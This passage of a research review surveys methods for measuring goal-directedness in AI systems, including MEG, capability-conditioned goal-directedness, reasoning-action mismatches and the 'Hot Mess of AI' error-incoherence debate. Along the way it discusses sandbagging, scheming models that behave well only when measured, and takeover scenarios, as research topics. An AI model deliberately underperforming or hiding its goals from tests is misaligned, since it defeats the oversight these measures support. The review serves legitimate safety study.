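| MEG | Records of behaviour, candidate goals, and a world in which to run other policies | Yes, with enough trials in each period |
| Agents and devices | One record, candidate goals and a map of the world | Yes, step by step, if it allows goals to switch |
| Policy sampling | A policy or a network's activations, and many labelled examples | Between snapshots, but it does not identify the goal |
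| Causal definition | Experiments that change what actions do | Only by repeating the experiments, with a yes-or-no result |

Researchers disagree about which approach is best. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that the method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because no goal is simpler to state than "goes left". MacDermott and colleagues reply that Kenton and colleagues' method depends on labelling some variables as "mechanisms", and that the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on the labels. They accept that the method's use of interventions is an advantage, and suggest that scoring MEG under changed conditions might combine the two approaches.

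A stricter alternative is to look for beliefs and goals in a system's inner workings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states behave like beliefs and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This test suits a perfect system better than a damaged one, because a system would fail it by making a single poor choice.

### Whether the goal is in the observer's eye

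All these methods depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a contradiction in measures based on Dennett's ideas. If a goal is whatever description helps an observer predict behaviour, several descriptions may be equally good, and a score measures only how well a system fits the observer's model.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first deciding where its boundary lies, which causes count as its own, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that temperature as its goal, just as the stuck mouse could count as having the goal of being on the left. They also cite the classic result that a utility function valuing every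 outcome equally fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

The boundary matters in practice for language-model agents. If another model supplies a misleading record of an agent's past messages, the agent itself has been altered if the record is part of it, whereas the same agent is responding to bad information if the record is part of its surroundings.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this view because it would make agency a matter of perspective rather than a property of the system. That consequence doesn't show that the view is false. Dennett gives a stronger reply, that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that people can discern only by adopting a particular strategy of prediction. *The intentional stance* sets out his argument that Martians who could predict everything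 people do from physics alone would still miss patterns that are really there if they never thought of people as having beliefs and goals. They could predict that one person will walk to the shop, another will cycle and a third will drive, without noticing that all three are going out for milk.

Two observers who agree on the mouse's world and the candidate goals will calculate the same MEG, which is enough for comparing the mouse before and after an injury. Speed depends on a frame of reference in a similar way. A train passenger's speed is different relative to the train and to the ground, but people who agree on which to use will get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about the assumptions.

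Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are easier to answer. In one, a mouse lives in a world where every path ends in the same black hole, so its behaviour can't show whether it wanted to go there. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0, as it does whenever actions don't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that world. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A tester could learn more by putting the mouse in a world where its choices affect the outcome.

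Their doubt about exactly what the mouse wants is harder to answer. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that goals have parts and that changing one part changes behaviour systematically. For example, a rat that wants the big yellow cheese and the small blue one will act differently from a rat that wants the big yellow one and the small pink one. A tester can therefore tell two similar goals apart by finding a situation where they lead to different actions. The tester could draw endless distinctions between goals, but needs only those that matter for the decision at hand.

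Choosing which goals to test is harder for machines than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for most animals in most situations, while a language model's goals and beliefs are both often uncertain. An unexpected action might reflect either the model's goals or its beliefs. A developer who tests only for the intended goals may learn that a model has stopped pursuing them, but not what it is pursuing instead.

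A second agent also makes it harder to measure how well a goal explains behaviour. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, one might walk away from it as a bluff, so its behaviour makes sense only given what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of options grows. An observer could replace the second mouse with one that follows a fixed routine, which would make it part of the environment. But the result would then apply only to that routine, which is a serious limitation when studying AI agents that work in groups.

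Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals. The vending-machine tests are simulations of this kind, and they revealed failures that nobody had predicted. But to explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its business, an observer still has to decide whether it had a false belief or a different goal.

### Looking for the goal inside

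Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining the inside of a system can reveal its goal when its behaviour is ambiguous. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

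The experiment gives reason to doubt that goals can be read directly from weights, but it used artificial tasks and simple classifiers, and it did not examine the networks' activations. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid, and they trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The reconstruction was right for about 70% of squares, and on average it placed the model and its target less than two squares from their actual positions.

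They then compared the model's moves with its reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Such a move suggests that the model was still heading for the target but using an inaccurate map, much as Ashby's machine with the altered sensor held the wrong value.

Some of these matches may be accidental, because a distorted map will make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the reconstructed map explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the map to show one position each for the model and the target when the activations suggest several nearby ones. Allowing several positions made the map fit the moves better than the real grid did, but it also let more moves count as right.

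Changing the activations would be a stronger test. If the model uses this map, altering the target's position on it should redirect the model, just as changing a single activation redirected the maze-solving network. Arghal and colleagues tried this by inserting activations from a grid in which the model or the target was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect, so they have not yet shown that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

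## Measuring unused ability and random error

A mouse that has half lost interest in cheese can get the same maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score as a mouse that can no longer see the cheese clearly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score that should distinguish them. The paper defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so a weak system that does its best counts as fully goal-directed.

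Their score, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), compares three levels of performance on the same task:

GD = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

"Actual" is the system's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full ability" is the average result the system would get if it fully used its abilities. The figures below are invented.

| | Random | Full ability | Actual | GD |
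|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 10 | 20 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Ability damaged | 10 | 15 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Ability intact, less of it used | 10 | 20 | 12 | 0.2 |

The two damaged systems get similar results, 13.5 and 12, but for different reasons. One has lost ability but uses the same share of what remains. The other could still reach 20 but uses little of that ability. A GD of 0 means a system does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated its ability.

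A tester has to measure ability again after the damage. A tester who used the old figure of 20 for the system with damaged ability would get a GD of 0.35 and wrongly conclude that it was trying half as hard. Severe damage also makes the score unstable, because full ability falls close to chance. If full ability is only 10.5, a result of 10.4 gives a GD of 0.8 and a result of 10.1 gives 0.2.

### Stacking blocks

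To estimate full ability, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that break down into parts and tested each part separately. All the tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, a language model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging *n* readings divides the typical error by √*n*, so for an 8-centimetre block the error falls from 0.8 centimetres with one reading to 0.4 with four.

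In a separate test, the model only had to state the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of the same size by adding one of the recorded errors to each block's true height and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of the stack over 10,000 simulations as the measure of the model's full ability.

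For example, suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. A tower of two random blocks averages 16 centimetres, and the tallest possible is 17. If the simulated builder averages 16.9 and the real model averages 16.4, the real model's GD is (16.4 − 16)/(16.9 − 16), or 0.44.

In a second task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the status messages included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task was the same as the third, except that the model did not know the heights.

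Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more. The towers were worse than they could have been. This looks like goal neglect, although nobody had told the model how many measurements to take.

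A model's GD does not always match its performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but the two leading models had high GD because they built towers about as well as in the separate test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was the whole task but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their GD was lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something fairly general about a model.

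Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated ability.

A separate test measured persistence by asking the model to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a height the researchers had set in advance, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, ranking models by the average height they reached gave much the same order as ranking them by GD. This supports GD, because the test does not depend on any estimate of ability. But a model could also keep rebuilding because it is stuck in a loop, as some weaker models were when they measured the same block over and over. Researchers could check for this with a method borrowed from outcome devaluation, telling the model that nobody needs the tower any more and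 seeing whether it stops.

### When the ability test is also affected

GD works only if a system tries harder on the short tests than on the whole task. Suppose a system could reach 20 but tries so little on the short tests that the tester estimates its ability at 15. If its actual result is 13.5, its GD is 0.7, and it looks the same as the system with damaged ability. This method would suit patients who act normally when prompted, because a short test is a kind of prompt. A patient who did not respond to prompts would seem to have lost the ability itself.

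Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. Their results support this on average, since otherwise they would have found no gap. But the assumption could be wrong for a particular model, and would certainly be wrong for one that deliberately hid its ability in both tests.

A low GD also doesn't show why the ability goes unused. The system may have lost its drive, or it may be pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times.

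The researchers left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. This makes towers easier to compare, but a monitor using GD that did the same might discard the agents that had stopped pursuing the goal. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's replies. The results are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

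In *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, one commenter objects that GD can be measured only when a task divides cleanly into parts and performance on the parts predicts the overall score. Running a vending-machine business, for example, would be hard to divide that way. The commenter also doubts that GD captures the kind of goal-directedness needed for scheming, in which a system secretly works towards its own ends. However, the commenter thinks GD could help to detect models that underperform on purpose. It could do so if the models underperform on the whole task but not on the parts.

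### Working out one action and taking another

A model sometimes works out the right action and then takes a different one in the same reply. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Their test gives a model several buttons, each with a different average reward, and 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. The model has to try enough buttons to find a good one, but every press on a bad button leaves fewer for the better ones.

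Upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm for this problem, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for buttons with fewer presses. At each step it presses the button with the highest score, so it occasionally returns to buttons it has rarely pressed.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) Typically, the model worked out that it should try a new button but then pressed one it had already tried.

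This resembles Luria's patient, who said that he must raise his hand but did not move it. But pressing a familiar button isn't always a mistake. There is no point in exploring on the last press, and in a test with 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB because 50 presses were too few for its exploration to be worthwhile. This explains little of the models' failure to explore with 10 buttons, where they mostly stopped trying new ones after about 10 presses, with 40 left. Even the larger models had tried only six or seven by then.

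When the researchers arranged for every button to be tried at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as UCB. It could use information well but did not explore enough to gather it. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, instead tended to copy frequent actions. When one action appeared many times in its record, it chose that action 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. This copying may also have contributed to drift in the trading simulation.

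Training narrowed the gap. After Schmied and colleagues rewarded the 2B model for reasoning that led to good results, it tried more buttons. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers expect larger models to have the same weaknesses but did not test any.

Comparing a model's written reasoning with its actions is a good way to detect a goal that has stopped governing behaviour. The tester needs tasks with a known right answer, and needs to know how often the reasoning and actions disagreed before the change, since even an undamaged model may have many mismatches. The method would miss a model whose reasoning and actions had changed together, for example one that now reasoned carefully about how to reach a different goal. It could also mislead if the reasoning had little to do with how the model chose its actions.

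### Consistent errors and random ones

If a model fails the same task many times, it may fail in the same way each time or in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average:

Error = bias² + variance

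Error incoherence = variance / error

In the table below, four invented models answer the same question four times, and the correct answer is 10.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Model B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Model C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 9.8, 10.4, 9.8, 10.4 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

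Model D is almost perfect but has a higher error incoherence than model C, because the score measures the kind of error, not the amount.

Hägele and colleagues usually had each model answer at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they applied the same idea to the probabilities that the model gave to the options. For SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software, they recorded which automatic checks the agent's code passed. An agent's error is consistent if its code fails the same check every time and random if it fails a different check each time.

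The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Besides coding, the tasks covered science, general knowledge and attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as a stated desire to survive.

On every task, errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models reason for longer about hard questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more random in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

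This does not show that long reasoning causes random errors. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may instead indicate that the model was already uncertain. Long arguments may also make more of the answer options look plausible than short ones do, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models.

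The findings on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became slightly more random, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and bias shrank faster than variance as size increased. They infer that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

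Averaging several attempts reduces random error but not consistent error. If model C averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on science questions. Testers can use averaging as a simple check, since a fault that disappears with averaging was random. However, an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

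Error incoherence could reveal a change that makes a system consistently wrong. If retraining turned model D into model A, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0, which might mean that the system has a new goal or just that it makes a new mistake. If retraining turned D into B, the score would rise only from 0.9 to 1 while the error grew ninetyfold, so a tester has to report the total error as well. For a baseline, the tester needs many attempts at the same tasks from before the change, using tasks that have correct answers.

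### Why random error does not mean the lack of a goal

An archer with shaky hands may scatter her arrows evenly around the bullseye. Her error is almost all variance, but she is clearly aiming at something. Similarly, a patient with a purpose tremor spills his water while trying to drink it. If another archer has a bent sight and hits the same spot to the left of the target every time, his error is almost all bias, but he isn't trying to hit that spot.

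RobertM makes a similar point about bias in an online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The smaller networks in the surface experiment had high bias because they were too weak to reach the right point, not because they were heading for a wrong one. He adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

He also disputes the emphasis on size. By his reading, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors in most of the experiments that compared sizes. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the larger ones made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. He does not dispute the finding about longer reasoning.

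Random behaviour can serve a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always plays rock is easy to beat, and the best defence is to choose at random. A commenter on the critique raises this objection, and *Why Be Random?* gives the example of AlphaZero, a champion Go program that randomises which moves it explores. The objection matters little for the coding results, because two different programs that pass every check both have zero error. It matters more for the open-ended safety questions, because these had no correct answer and Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied.

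Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* won some concessions. One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The earlier abstract used "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but he defends the paper, arguing that two of its three main comparisons link greater intelligence with more random errors and the third is mixed. However, one of those two is a survey of opinions, which is weak evidence about how models behave.

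### Whether an incoherent system is safer

That survey comes from an earlier essay in which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In a well-known argument about AI risk, a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal takes over the world as a step towards that goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the machine would have to be far more single-minded than any human. If it is incoherent instead, its failures should look more like industrial accidents. They should also be less surprising, because developers would notice incoherence at every stage, whereas a coherent system with a wrong goal might cooperate until the difference between its goal and theirs mattered.

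Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six others by coherence. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He suggests that clever behaviour may look incoherent just because people find it harder to understand.

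Critics mostly accept that intelligent agents can be messy but deny that this makes them safe. In a discussion of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter points out that people control the fate of trees, even though people sabotage themselves and trees don't. The notes recommend asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that the theory's definition of coherence tends to rate very simple systems as more coherent, since Sohl-Dickstein puts a thermostat at the coherent extreme.

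Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this when he suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the coherent share falls from a half to a fifth, effectiveness still rises from 50 to 200. So even if the theory is right, a less coherent system could be more dangerous.

RobertM asks why a model with a tiny error that is nearly all variance should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answers that if such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained into it, it would be unlikely to pursue the same goal in other copies or at other times. This is an advantage, because copies with different wrong goals would find it hard to work together.

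It is less of an advantage if each copy can do serious harm alone. Suppose an agent picks a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and then pursues it competently. Its errors would look random across runs, even though it was coherent within each one. A commenter who defends the paper thinks such an agent would be unstable, because without a good memory of its choice it would pick a different goal the next day. But language-model agents reread their own records, and in the trading simulation some followed the record against their instructions. A goal picked up by accident could therefore last for a whole task. To detect this, a tester would have to check whether the errors within one run serve the same goal, which Hägele and colleagues did not measure.

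RobertM also says that the paper rules out scheming by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the test includes a situation in which the schemer acts on its real goal. If it behaves well whenever someone is measuring, its few errors could be random.

Random failures are easier to guard against when an agent can compare several attempts before acting, but they are no safer than systematic ones when a single mistake can cause a disaster. An agent with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each run has a 63% chance of causing at least one in 100 runs. Hägele and colleagues also accept that incoherence does not protect against badly chosen training goals. They worry that as models improve and other errors shrink, goals that developers specified wrongly will cause most of the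 remaining error.

### Right moves on a wrong map

Consistent errors can come from a false belief as easily as from a wrong goal, and results alone can't separate the two. Examining a model's activations can help somewhat. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a map of a grid from a language model's activations, and more than half of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if that map were accurate.

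The share of wrong moves that fitted the map ranged from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes with no loops. Part of this difference may be due to chance matches. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the target, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly distorted map. In a maze with no loops, only one direction is ever right, so chance matches should be rarer. The high share in open grids may therefore be weaker evidence of mistaken beliefs than it appears.

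The results also depend on when a tester reads the model's activations. The reconstructed map was right for about 75% of squares before the model began reasoning about its move, but for only 60% afterwards. Meanwhile, the accuracy of predicting the model's next move from its activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (guessing would give 25%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from its surroundings to its next step. If a tester read the map before the original model reasoned but after a compressed model did, they could mistake this normal shift for damage.

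If both readings come from the same point, the method could locate some kinds of damage. Suppose a compressed model starts to miss its target. If its map has become less accurate but its moves still fit it, the fault is probably in its beliefs. If the map is as accurate as before but the moves no longer fit it, the model has either become worse at planning or stopped heading for the target.

A new goal would be harder to recognise this way. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues gave the model two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the target slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). But their reconstructed maps could label a square only as a wall, an open space, the model, the target or padding outside the grid, so they couldn't show that the model was heading for a key.

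The baseline for this measure takes more work than the others. A tester needs activations from many known grids to train the network that reconstructs the map. After damage, that network may fail even if the map is intact, because the model now stores it differently. The tester would then have to train a new network. They would also need to know how often moves fit a map by chance, which they could estimate by comparing the model's moves with maps from unrelated grids.
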